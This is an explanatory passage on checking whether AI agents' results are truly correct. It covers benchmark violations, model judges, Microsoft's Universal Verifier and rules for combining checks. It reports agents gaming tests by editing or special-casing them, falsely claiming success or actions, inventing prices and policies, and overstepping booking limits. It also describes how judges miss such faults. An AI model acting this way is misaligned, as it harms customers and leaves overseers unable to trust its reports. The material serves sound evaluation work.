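| Policy faithfulness | What the agent said about the rules and the rules themselves | Kimi-K2-Thinking told a customer about a 48-hour free cancellation period that doesn't exist |
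| Execution consistency | What the agent said it did, or would do, and its tool calls | GPT-5 agreed to a transfer or cancellation and never made the call |
| Data faithfulness | The facts the agent reported and the data it had read | Kimi-K2-Thinking gave a departure time of 5 pm for a flight that leaves at 11 pm |

Two more tests ask whether the agent followed the user's stated wishes and whether it answered every direct question. The adjusted success is then

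U′ = U × t₁ × t₂ × t₃ × t₄ × t₅ × t₆

where U is 1 if the benchmark counts the run as a success, and each t is 1 if the run passes that test. Everything else is 0, so a single violation cancels the success.

Cao and colleagues applied this to the shop and airline tasks in τ-bench, which mainly compares the final database with a reference. Three models attempted each task four times, and GPT-5 judged the conversations.

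| Model and domain | Success rate | Success rate without violations | Successes with a violation | All four attempts succeeded | All four succeeded without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
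| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

Depending on the model and domain, 27% to 78% of the successes contained a violation. In retail, Mistral had a higher success rate than Kimi but gave customers wrong information more often, and it did worse than Kimi once violations counted.

Some of the violations were serious. In one Mistral run, a customer wanted to upgrade a plane ticket. The agent made up a price difference of $69 without looking up the fares, the customer agreed to pay it, and the agent then charged $209 to the customer's gift card. The task called for the upgrade, so the run received full marks.

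In a GPT-5 run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up the account and found an ordinary membership, but then transferred the customer to a human colleague with a note calling them a Gold member. This run passed too, because the database hadn't changed, but the colleague might well have relied on the note and granted compensation the customer wasn't due.

### How far to trust these figures

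Because a model did the judging, the researchers read all 131 airline successes it had flagged and confirmed violations in 124. Without the other seven, 25% of GPT-5's airline successes, 35% of Kimi's and 75% of Mistral's still contain violations, so the judge's false alarms don't explain the result.

The review covered only flagged runs, so it can't show how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs alongside those of its competitors. If it was more lenient with its own, its true lead over the other two is smaller than reported.

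The review also found faults in the benchmark. In one task, a customer with a family emergency wants to cancel a ticket, which the airline's rules don't allow. GPT-5 refused to cancel or change it, searched for other flights and offered a new booking, which the rules permit. The customer accepted, but the program playing the customer ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 couldn't make the booking.

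The run passed only because of that accident. If the agent had made the booking, the database would have changed and the run would have failed, even though the task's written criteria forbid only cancelling or changing the old reservation.

Cao and colleagues blame the simulated customer for the missing booking. But they count a similar missing action against Mistral in a run that also ended with the customer's confirmation. That run had other violations, so it would have stopped counting as a success anyway.

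Other researchers have found problems with the same airline tasks. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page describes a cleaned-up version that keeps 26 of the original 50 tasks and leaves out those with wrong answers, contradictory rules or unclear requests. Sierra, which maintains the benchmark, has since added many fixes.

Results from CXBench, a newer test, suggest that the gap isn't limited to τ-bench. Seven models attempted 120 tasks in six regulated fields, such as banking and insurance. They got the right result in 69.3% of runs, but they also followed every required step in only 13.8% of runs. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each got the right result in 77.5% of runs, but GLM-5.1 also followed every required step in 21.7% of runs and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 13.3%.

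### Not all violations matter equally

In both studies, a single minor lapse fails a run, so the totals are hard to interpret. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and has a model check each run against them. Of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score for its result, 48 contained at least one violation.

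However, 449 of the 723 instances it logged for this model were breaches of one minor rule, which says not to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message. Another model, o4-mini, never broke that rule, but in seven instances it changed an account without verifying the customer's identity, which would worry most companies much more. The tool can also count one mistake twice if it has extracted the same rule in two forms.

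The choice of rules can greatly change a score. Yu and colleagues normally let their software submit the final form once the customer has confirmed it. In a mode where GPT-5.4 submitted the form itself, it passed on both result and steps in only 0.8% of runs. When they removed the checks on how the form was submitted, the same runs scored 18.3%. The studies are good evidence that correct results often hide violations, but the percentages are hard to interpret without knowing which rules were checked.

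The method also depends on a written policy. Without one, two of the four integrity tests have nothing to compare the agent with, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. The method cannot check unwritten conventions that experienced staff follow.

### What only the trace can show

Several of these violations are wrong outcomes that the benchmark missed because its comparison was too narrow. The customer with the gift card approved a charge of $69. If the approved outcome had included that price, the $209 charge wouldn't have matched it. The note about the Gold member was a message to a colleague, and a validator that could see outgoing messages could have compared it with the account. The bank could record each notice it gives and require that record for every dispute.

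If an agent skips an identity check and the caller really is the account holder, the result is entirely correct, so no comparison of results, however wide, would reveal the skipped check. But if 1 caller in 1,000 is an impostor, an agent that never checks identity will give the other 999 access to their own accounts and the impostor access to somebody else's. A validator therefore has to look in the trace to see whether the agent made the check.

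### Passing the check without doing the job

Sometimes the result itself is wrong but passes the check, because the agent has met the check's criteria without achieving what the check was meant to verify. Researchers call this reward hacking, a term from training, where a model can learn to earn a reward without doing the intended task. Much of the evidence comes from programming, where agents can often read the tests used to grade their work.

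*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured whether agents would break their instructions to pass tests, by altering the tests so that they contradicted the instructions. For example, the instructions could ask for a program that recognises prime numbers, while one test treats 7 as not prime. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions when the two conflicted, so any pass meant that the agent had broken them. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that made an exception for the tested case.

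GPT-5 passed 76% of realistic SWE-bench-based tasks with one wrong expected value and 54% of those with two contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of short programming puzzles with one wrong expected value.

Agents could not pass these tasks honestly, so the figures don't show how often they cheat in ordinary work. But OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro found that tests requiring something the instructions never mention are not rare.

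Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory tests from 92% to 1% for the puzzles, but only from 66% to 54% for the realistic tasks. Letting the agent stop and ask for human help reduced that 54% to 9%, but made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, although the agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks.

More recent models still look for shortcuts. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every frontier model tested looked for the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems.

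Code can also fit the tests too closely without any intent to cheat. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests of each feature and hidden tests that combined features. In a database task, the agent could see one test for joining tables and another for grouping rows, but not a test that did both. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests and did worse on the hidden ones. The gap tended to be wider for larger programs.

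The researchers treat this gap as a measure of reward hacking. That is fair for the agent whose 2,900-line "compiler" just memorised the test inputs. But an agent that tried in good faith but failed to make the features work together would leave the same kind of gap. A validator can handle both cases by keeping some of its tests out of the agent's reach. It should also treat any change to the visible tests as a side effect unless the user asked for it.

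### When rules about the path reject good work

Although results can be badly misleading, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises against specifying every step. The company has found that checking for particular tool calls in a particular order is too rigid, because agents regularly find valid methods that the test's designers didn't think of. The article says it is often better to judge what the agent produced. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex tasks.

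There is some evidence that a general score for the path adds little. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents write tests for 158 known bugs. They already knew whether each test ran and failed on the faulty code, and how much work it had taken. They then asked whether a model's rating of the agent's work helped predict a hidden result, namely whether the test would pass after the developers' fix but still fail after an unrelated change.

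Ratings from four smaller judges did not clearly improve the prediction. Ratings from a larger one, Qwen3-32B, improved it by 0.05 in AUC, the probability of ranking a good test above a bad one. Simple counts, such as how many files the agent had read, could provide most of that gain. Stronger judges might do better, but for finding out whether the work is good, improving the test of the work is probably a better use of effort.

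A softer approach is to compare the agent's path with several successful ones. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) merges at least five passing runs of each coding task into a map of acceptable routes. It classes 122 of 1,136 passing runs (10.7%) as "lucky", for reasons such as retrying blindly or never verifying the fix. This method accepts more variety than a single reference path, but an agent with a new approach could still get a low score. The label also describes only how the agent worked, so the code from a "lucky" run may be no worse than the rest.

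None of this is an argument against checking a step that matters in its own right. Anthropic's own sample test for a refund agent requires the agent to verify the customer's identity. The rule can be as simple as

identity check before any change to the account

which leaves the agent free to do everything else in whatever order it likes. Rules about consent and legally required notices can take the same form. A full list of expected tool calls would also fail an agent for looking up the order before the customer's address, which harms nobody.

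People can disagree about what even a short rule permits. In a τ²-bench task, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the airline's policy forbids. The policy does allow cabin upgrades on such tickets, and passengers in the higher cabins may change flights, so Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded the ticket first and then changed the flight. The run counted as a failure because the benchmark's correct outcome was a refusal.

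Anthropic considers the upgrade a better solution for the customer, although The Decoder reports that the company accepts that some would call it reward hacking. The system card, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*, describes the model as keeping to the letter of the policy. The case is a weak example of strict path rules going wrong, because τ²-bench compares results and its approved outcome was too narrow to include an upgrade.

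In the review of τ-bench, one of Kimi's violations was leaving out the same exception that another agent failed for using. Kimi told a customer that basic economy tickets can't be changed and didn't mention the possibility of an upgrade. The airline's written policy doesn't settle whether it is happy to sell the upgrade or wants these passengers to keep the flight they booked. Until the airline decides, a validator can't tell whether the agent that used the exception found a good solution or a loophole.

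## Can a model judge whether the outcome is right?

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and buy it on Amazon. An ordinary program would struggle to check the result. The request is loosely worded, and the magazines may recommend different products for different skin types. The user's software also can't read Amazon's database to compare its state before and after the task. It has only a list of the agent's clicks and some screenshots, which somebody has to interpret.

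A model acting as a judge can do the interpreting. Cao and colleagues used one to check whether agents had broken rules while reaching correct results, but a judge can also decide whether the result itself is right.

### How good are judges?

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges on runs by web agents. The dataset contains 1,302 runs by four models, on tasks such as shopping, posting in forums and updating IT schedules. An expert reviewed each run and recorded whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had taken unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, and whether it had repeated actions without making progress.

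No judge reached 70% precision, meaning that more than 30% of the runs each judge approved had actually failed. In one case, the user wanted to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put it in the cart and stopped, and the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

The benchmarks' own programs made the opposite mistake, rejecting answers that were correct. Their precision was 83.8%, but they passed only 55.9% of the real successes, a measure called recall. One program rejected an answer that correctly named Acadia National Park because the agent had written a full sentence and the program accepted only the name.

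Judges did far worse on side effects, where the best precision was 14.1%. The published percentages imply that 72 of the 1,106 runs in the main test set had side effects. A GPT-4o judge found 66 of them but flagged roughly 860 runs in total. Its precision was 7.7%, compared with 6.5% if it had flagged every run. This may be partly due to the wording of the question, since almost any unnecessary click "could" cause a side effect.

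In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026), newer judges assessed 292 runs from the same benchmark. The last column below is the F1 score for side effects, which is high only if precision and recall are both high.

| Judge | Precision (success) | Recall (success) | F1 (side effects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 test | 69.8% | 83.1% | 14.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 test | 69.4% | 76.3% | 21.4% |
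| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 34.8% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 89.3% | 54.3% | 30.0% |

The two tests used different samples and instructions, so small differences in their results mean little. But the newer judges are clearly stricter, passing fewer failed runs and rejecting many more successful ones. Some of this may come from where the pass mark is set. Opus 5.5 scored a successful run above a failed one 93% of the time, so a lower pass mark could recover some of the successes it rejected. Even the newest judges are still poor at judging side effects.

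### How the Universal Verifier works

Microsoft's Universal Verifier breaks the judgement into smaller parts. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly these steps.

1. A model writes a list of criteria from the request alone, each worth a number of points.
2. It scores the criteria using only the record of the agent's actions.
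3. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and the software keeps the most relevant ones for each.
4. A model scores the criteria again, this time with the evidence from those screenshots.
5. A separate pass looks for side effects.
6. A model decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

An early version wrote the criteria and scored them in one step, and it tended to choose criteria that fitted what the agent had done, as a human reviewer might. Writing the criteria first prevents this, but they can still be wrong. One user wanted a live music event in Nashville and some songs by the artists. The early version also required a ticket price, a link to the event and links to the songs, so the agent got 5 points out of 9 and failed. Without these requirements, which the user hadn't asked for, the same run got 5 out of 6 and passed. Microsoft informally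 estimated that better criteria alone accounted for about half of the improvement in agreement with people.

The criteria must also be independent, or the verifier can deduct points for the same mistake several times. In one task, an agent had to find the member of NSYNC or the Backstreet Boys with the longest surname and report his net worth. It wrongly chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The verifier deducted points for the choice but not for reporting Timberlake's net worth. Some criteria apply only under certain conditions. For example, the price of a window seat counts only if there is a flight on the requested dates.

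Choosing screenshots separately for each criterion helps because the evidence is spread across the run. In the face-wash task, the best evidence of which product the magazine recommended was a screenshot from the middle of the run, which a judge that checked only the end would have missed. The last screenshot was the best evidence of the purchase.

Comparing the two rounds of scoring can expose invented claims. One agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the page it had opened showed 2.8%. When the agent's account conflicts with the screenshots, the verifier relies on the screenshots.

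The score for the agent's conduct is

r = points earned / points available

counting only the criteria that apply. The verdict on the result is a separate yes or no. If a website demands a login the agent doesn't have, and the agent reports this clearly, it can get full marks for conduct and still fail on the result. A developer improving the agent needs both answers, but a user waiting for a parcel mostly needs the second.

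This takes a lot of computation. A run with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65 model calls, though many of them can be made at the same time.

### Why side effects need their own pass

Criteria written from the request can't list everything the agent should leave alone. In Microsoft's example, a user asked an agent to compare shipping costs and delivery times for a coolant sensor at Amazon and AutoZone. The agent also put the sensor in the shopping cart. An agent could meet every criterion about shipping costs and delivery times and still leave an unwanted item in the cart.

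Unlike Agent-Diff, the Universal Verifier has no database to compare, so a model checks the run for lasting changes that the user didn't request and the criteria haven't already penalised. Such a side effect almost always makes the run fail on the result. It also lowers the conduct score by an amount that depends on its severity.

Across three benchmarks and two agents, the verifier recorded between 2 and 20 side effects per 1,000 runs, compared with about 400 to 1,080 false or invented claims. Rosset and colleagues don't report how many of the side effects were real or how many the pass missed. The low counts could mean that agents rarely changed anything they shouldn't in these tasks, or that the pass missed most of the unwanted changes. The experts in AgentRewardBench found about 65 side effects per 1,000 runs, although they answered a broader question about different tasks. A pass over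 screenshots also can't detect a change that never appeared on screen.

### Does the verifier agree with people?

Simple agreement between two reviewers can be misleading. If each passes 80% of runs at random, they will agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), although their verdicts mean nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here, pₒ is the share of runs on which the reviewers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

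Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on 246 runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model that operates a web browser. Microsoft experts labelled 140 of the runs, and at least two annotators working for another company, Browserbase, labelled each of the other 106. They compared the verifier with two earlier judges. WebVoyager's judge uses up to 30 screenshots and the agent's final answer, while WebJudge selects the screenshots most relevant to the task as a whole. The false-positive rate is the share of failed runs that a judge passed.

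| Judge | κ (140 runs) | False positives (140 runs) | κ (106 runs) | False positives (106 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager with GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 0.13 | 60% |
| WebVoyager with GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 0.36 | 28% |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 0.26 | 40% |
| WebJudge with GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 0.31 | 26% |
| Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 0.58 | 8% |

Running the older judges on a newer model greatly reduced their false positives, but their overall agreement remained well below the Universal Verifier's, so the verifier's design seems to matter. The verifier also rejected nearly a third of the successful runs in both sets.

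Both sets of figures may be too favorable to the verifier. The developers used the 140 runs to improve it, so it should do well on them. For the 106 runs, the table uses the labels annotators gave after seeing the verifier's verdicts. With the labels they gave beforehand, κ was only 0.39, and the verifier rejected 62% of the runs they considered successful.

The paper claims that the verifier agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. Two annotators who hadn't seen the verifier's verdict agreed with each other at a κ of 0.57, so the claim doesn't hold for independent judgements of the result. It roughly holds for judgements of conduct, where people disagree with each other more.

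The annotators changed 34 of their verdicts on the result after seeing the verifier's, 31 of them from success to failure. At least some of these changes were corrections. In one run, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the right filters and the annotator passed the run, but the verifier flagged a cheaper car still visible in the results. In other cases, the annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation. The true agreement is probably between the two figures.

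### Could an AI agent have built it?

Designing the verifier took one expert about three weeks and 32 experiments. Microsoft then gave the job to an automated research agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had the design principles and the program, but it had to write all the model instructions itself. The expert's instructions ran to about 2,000 lines.

The agent finished in about a day. Its agreement with people on the result levelled off at a κ of about 0.55, compared with about 0.7 for the expert's best version. Microsoft describes this as 70% of the expert's quality in 5% of the time. The agent mostly fixed individual failures by adjusting a threshold or tightening a phrase. The largest gains came from general rules that the expert worked out after reading many failed cases, such as separating trivial faults from serious ones.

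When the agent started from the expert's best version, it improved that version further. Part of the improvement may be chance, because κ ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 across attempts with identical instructions, and the agent tested its changes on the same 140 runs.

### Learning the essential steps from successful runs

If a task comes up often, a company can give the judge much less to decide by recording a few successful runs and checking whether a new one follows the same course. Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026), in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, do this with 2 to 10 runs. Their example is an agent that opens VS Code, a program for editing code, and searches for some text. Two successful runs might look like this:

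start menu → launch → loading screen → main window → search box → results

start menu → launch → main window → search box → results

The software merges them into one map, which has two routes from "launch" to "main window". To do this, it has to recognise when two screenshots show the same stage. It first compares them visually, and if the result is inconclusive, it asks a model whether the differences are meaningful.

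It then looks for dominators, an idea from compilers. Screen A dominates screen B if every route from the start to B passes through A. Every route to the results passes through the start menu, the launch, the main window and the search box, so these are essential. The loading screen is optional because one route skips it. A new run passes if it contains all the essential screens in the right order and ends on the right one.

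In the test, the software learned from 3 successful runs and then classified 25 others correctly, 11 successes and 14 failures. The agent's own reports were correct about 82% of the time. The result is promising, but the test was very easy because 11 of the 14 failures came from the same artificial fault, a missing extension. The software was worse at identifying why a run had failed. It correctly attributed 8 of the 11 product faults but only 1 of the 3 failures caused by the agent.

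With only three example runs, an optional screen can look essential. A loading screen that appears 70% of the time has a 34% chance of appearing in all three, and the software would then reject correct runs that lack it. It would also reject an agent that found a new route. Because extra screens don't count against a run, an agent that deleted a file before reaching the search results would pass. The method can check whether the agent reached the goal by a known route, but it needs a separate check for side effects.

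### When a judge gets stricter without getting better

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested whether using a stronger model or giving the judge the rules would fix a lenient judge, using customer-service runs from τ²-bench. Two people labelled 120 of the 2,160 runs. In 11 of these, the agent had changed the database when it should have refused, for example by cancelling a booking against the airline's policy. Another 55 were correct in every respect.

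| Method | Forbidden changes it passed (of 11) | Correct runs it failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple write check | 0 | 2 |
| Comparison with the correct final database | 0 | 9 |

The policy made almost no difference to the weaker judges, but it made GPT-5.6 Sol catch every forbidden change and also reject most of the good work. Such a judge would be useless for approving tasks automatically, but it might help choose which runs a person should look at.

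The simple write check uses no model. It compares whether the task called for a change with whether one happened. Someone has to decide in advance whether the task calls for a change, but that is much easier than specifying the whole outcome. The check doesn't assess whether a change was the right one. In 53 runs, the people judged that the agent was wrong to change the data or wrong to leave it unchanged. The check caught only 24 of these runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol caught 34 without the policy.

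When Im asked the weakest judge to assess each of the 2,160 runs twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the database comparison only 56.2% of the time. Repeating a question is therefore a poor way to find out whether a judge is right.

### People disagree too

Any measure of a judge's accuracy depends on the labels the judge has to match. The two people in Im's study, the author and a colleague, agreed reasonably well on whether the agent had handled the request correctly (κ = 0.69). They agreed less on whether it had been right to change the data (0.48). They agreed least on whether it had followed the policy (0.31), even after meeting to settle on a clearer criterion.

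On that last question, none of the four main methods in the study did better than a rule that called every run compliant, which would have matched the final labels about 69% of the time. The labels may explain this as much as the methods do, since a judge can't reliably match an answer that two careful readers of the same policy disagree on.

Reviewers can also have different standards. An expert on Microsoft's team re-examined 30 AgentRewardBench runs that the original reviewers had counted as successes, and rejected 8 of them. In one, the user asked for the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent chose one with a phone screenshot. A reviewer could easily miss that or consider it close enough. A model judge can be more consistent about such cases than a group of people, but someone still has to decide which standard it applies.

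### Long traces bury the evidence

Model judges do better when the evidence is in one place. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, judges agreed strongly with people on simple questions, such as whether the agent had read a forbidden file. Outcome validation requires judging whether the agent followed its instructions, and the judges struggled with this because they had to track all its actions through long logs and work out their combined effect.

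*Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies agents that handle live transactions, similarly separates faults visible in a single turn of a conversation from those that depend on earlier turns.

Sometimes the evidence is too large for a model to judge in one request. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) has judges assess runs with up to hundreds of screenshots, which come to about 500 megabytes in a single request. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could accept that much. Selecting screenshots, as the Universal Verifier does, avoids the limit but makes the verdict depend on the selection. A screenshot that shows an unexpected change may be left out because it isn't relevant to any criterion.

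### When the judge relies on the agent's evidence

A judge that reads the agent's account of its work can pick up the agent's mistakes. In AgentRewardBench, one agent tried several times to apply a search filter and failed, then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and marked the run as successful.

Showing judges more of the agent's own reasoning may make some errors harder for them to detect. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, inserted errors into correct runs by medical agents and gave the resulting 416 faulty runs to six judges. The judges did much better when they saw the clinical evidence. Adding the agent's reasoning brought no overall improvement and lowered their detection of wrongly reported clinical values by 18 percentage points. Adding a rule-based program with access to the full patient record brought detection of the inserted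 errors to 97%.

A judge given too little information can also look more accurate than it is. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted errors into correct runs at a simulated support desk. Some errors left the agent's reply to the customer unchanged, such as refunding the right amount without checking eligibility. A judge given only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these errors, depending on the type. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because their requests and replies were identical.

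When the same model checked every step, it flagged all 200 of those errors and none of the 100 correct runs. It was much worse at spotting promises the agent had invented in its reply. Of four invented sentences, it flagged one every time and the other three only once in 42 cases. The model was small and fairly old, so a current one may do better, but the example shows that a judge can reliably catch one kind of error while missing most cases of another.

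A judge that raises no false alarms in 100 runs could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of a company's runs contained errors, nearly half of the judge's alarms could be false.

Asking several models to judge an outcome helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic verifiers, cites a finding that nine leading models together provide only about as much information as two independent votes. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) found a similar problem when it asked models which rules for a credit agent a program could check and which needed judgement. The models agreed on the obvious cases but made the same mistakes on the others.

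According to Wang and colleagues, a judge adds most when it reads something the agent didn't use, so different evidence is probably worth more than another opinion on the same evidence. They also recommend measuring how many of the agent's real errors the judge accepts, because overall accuracy can hide this. If 95% of runs are correct, a judge that passes every run is 95% accurate even though it catches no errors.

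*VeriCUA* (2026) presents a verifier that examines the state of the computer itself after the agent finishes. For the face wash, a validator could open the user's order history in a fresh browser session to check whether the order went through and whether the agent bought anything else.

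## How are the checks combined into one decision?

In August, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this, according to Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026).

The user got the classes, so a goal check would have passed the run. A check on the limits would have failed it, and a search for side effects would have found the other customer. When checks disagree, the software needs a rule for combining their results into one decision.

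### The steps in order

1. Before the agent starts, fix the approved outcome and the limits.
2. Run the task on changes that nobody else can see yet, wherever the systems allow this.
3. Establish from system records what changed, and whether the list of changes is complete.
4. Apply the four checks: goal, side effects, limits and later effects.
5. Decide whether to accept the changes, discard them, compensate for them, hold them or ask a person.
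6. Watch for later effects, at least until every scheduled job that reads the data has run once.

The software around the agent determines when a check runs, what evidence it gets and whether a failure blocks the next step (*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, 2026). That software needs testing too, and the survey suggests interrupting a task partway through. If the billing agent stops after 20 of its 40 refunds, the software should find out which refunds went through before it tries again, because starting over would refund 20 customers twice.

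### Which checks can block a result?

The simplest way to combine several checks is to average them, but a good average can hide a serious failure. In AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, Amazon's cloud business describes a trust score for agents that gives accuracy a weight of 25%, efficiency 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance 20% each. An agent with no points for safety and full marks for everything else would score

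0.25 × 100 + 0.15 × 100 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.20 × 100 + 0.20 × 100 = 80

which falls in the tier AWS calls "trusted". AWS therefore also sets a minimum for safety that high marks elsewhere can't make up for.

A veto does the same for a single task. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026), a paper on agents that help run wireless networks, has a compact rule:

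- approve if every vote is "approve"
- reject if any vote is a veto
- ask a person otherwise

One of the paper's verifiers, for example, vetoes any change that would leave part of the network with less than its guaranteed minimum resources. The rule for combining votes counts only those it receives, and refers the decision to a person only if there are none. If the one verifier that would have rejected a change crashes and the others approve, the change is still approved. An outcome validator should refer the decision to a person whenever a check returns no answer.

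Vetoes also block some good work. If four checks each have a veto and independently reject 5% of good runs, only about 81% (0.95⁴) of good runs pass. So it makes sense to give a veto only to checks that rarely reject good work.

| Check | What it should be able to do |
|---|---|
| Limits on objects, amounts, recipients and environments | Veto, because a program can compare exact values |
| Changes outside the approved outcome | Veto, if the approved outcome includes routine effects such as automatic emails |
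| Missing changes | Stop the task from counting as finished, without necessarily discarding the work done so far |
| Completeness of the list of changes | Prevent automatic acceptance if anything might be missing from the list |
| Likely later effects | Veto if the company's real rules, run on a copy, show harm, and otherwise call for review |
| A model judge's opinion | Call for review only |

Im's tests support the last row, though it may seem harsh. The only model judge that caught every forbidden change also failed 40 of 55 correct runs. A judge's approval shouldn't cancel a veto either. In an example from *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling payments between AI agents, a coding agent completes its task but also adds a software package that the rules forbid. A model judge relies on the agent's own report and passes the work. A human engineer reads the code changes and also passes the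 work, without flagging the package. A fixed rule about packages catches the violation.

The response in that example falls between full acceptance and full rejection because the goal and the rules have separate verdicts. The coding agent's side gets $1,300 of the $1,500 fee. The other $200 goes towards repair, and a $500 deposit stays on hold for 24 hours in case of an appeal.

### From verdict to response

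The right response depends on whether the changes are still on hold.

| What the checks found | Changes still on hold | Changes already permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Everything matches and the list is complete | Accept | Accept |
| Something is missing, but nothing else is wrong | Hold, add what is missing and check again | Add what is missing |
| There is an unauthorised change or a broken limit | Discard | Restore the old state if this is safe, and otherwise compensate |
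| The list of changes may be incomplete | Hold or discard | Stop dependent tasks and investigate |
| Only a judge or an uncertain forecast objects | Hold and ask a person | Ask a person |

AWS's *Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a time limit for changes on hold, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the software falls back on a safe default, typically blocking the operation. Blocking is usually safe for a deletion but less clearly so for a refund, since the customer is still waiting for the money.

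AWS also recommends showing the reviewer the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the possible consequences, because the proposed action alone gives the reviewer little to judge. Evidence that the reviewer can test may be even more useful. The verifier in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) gives its evidence with each verdict and lists any points it couldn't settle. In one case, a benchmark had rewarded a program that broke a condition stated in the task, and the verifier saved a test that anyone could run to see the program fail. On 445 runs of command-line tasks, the verifier also matched the benchmark's official results better than the strongest ordinary model judge in the comparison.

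### Working through the refunds

The company approved 40 refunds, and the billing agent made 46.

| | Refunds | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40 | $1,200 |
| Approved and made | 38 | $1,140 |
| Approved but missing | 2 | $60 |
| Made but not approved | 8 | $240 |
| Made in total | 46 | $1,380 |

There are 10 mistakes here, but the count is over by only 6 and the total by only $180, because the 2 missing refunds offset 2 of the extra ones.

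A loose check on the total could miss even that excess. It is 15% of $1,200, so the batch would pass a check with a 15% margin or a spending cap of $1,500. If the agent had missed 8 customers instead of 2, the total would have been exactly $1,200 despite 16 mistakes.

The validator can compare the names of everyone who received money with the 40 customers to find the 2 who are missing and the 5 who shouldn't be there. To find the 3 repeated refunds, it also has to count the refunds for each duplicate charge.

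The basic comparison in *Beyond Approved Actions* counts writes, so it would reject 46 refunds but accept 40, even if 8 of them went to the wrong people. For this task, EffectMatch would also have to check which charge each refund belongs to.

| Fault | Which check finds it | If the refunds are on hold | If the company has already paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 customers got nothing | Goal | Add their refunds | Pay them now |
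| 5 customers had bought two items | Side effects, and the limit on objects | Discard these refunds | Recover $150 or write it off |
| 3 customers got a second refund | Side effects, and the limit of one refund per charge | Discard the repeats | Recover $90 or write it off |
| 8 emails announced wrong refunds | Side effects | The emails never go out | Send 8 corrections |
| The fraud rule suspends 3 accounts | Later effects | This never happens | Exempt the accounts before the rule runs that night, or restore them afterwards |

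The other 38 emails are harmless, so the company should have included one email per refund in the approved outcome.

If the refunds are on hold, EffectMatch would discard all 46 and the agent would have to start again. A validator designed for this task could keep the 38 correct refunds and add the 2 missing ones, since no refund depends on another. It couldn't safely split a payment from Alice to Bob this way. With either method, the company ends up paying $1,200 and the customers notice at most a delay.

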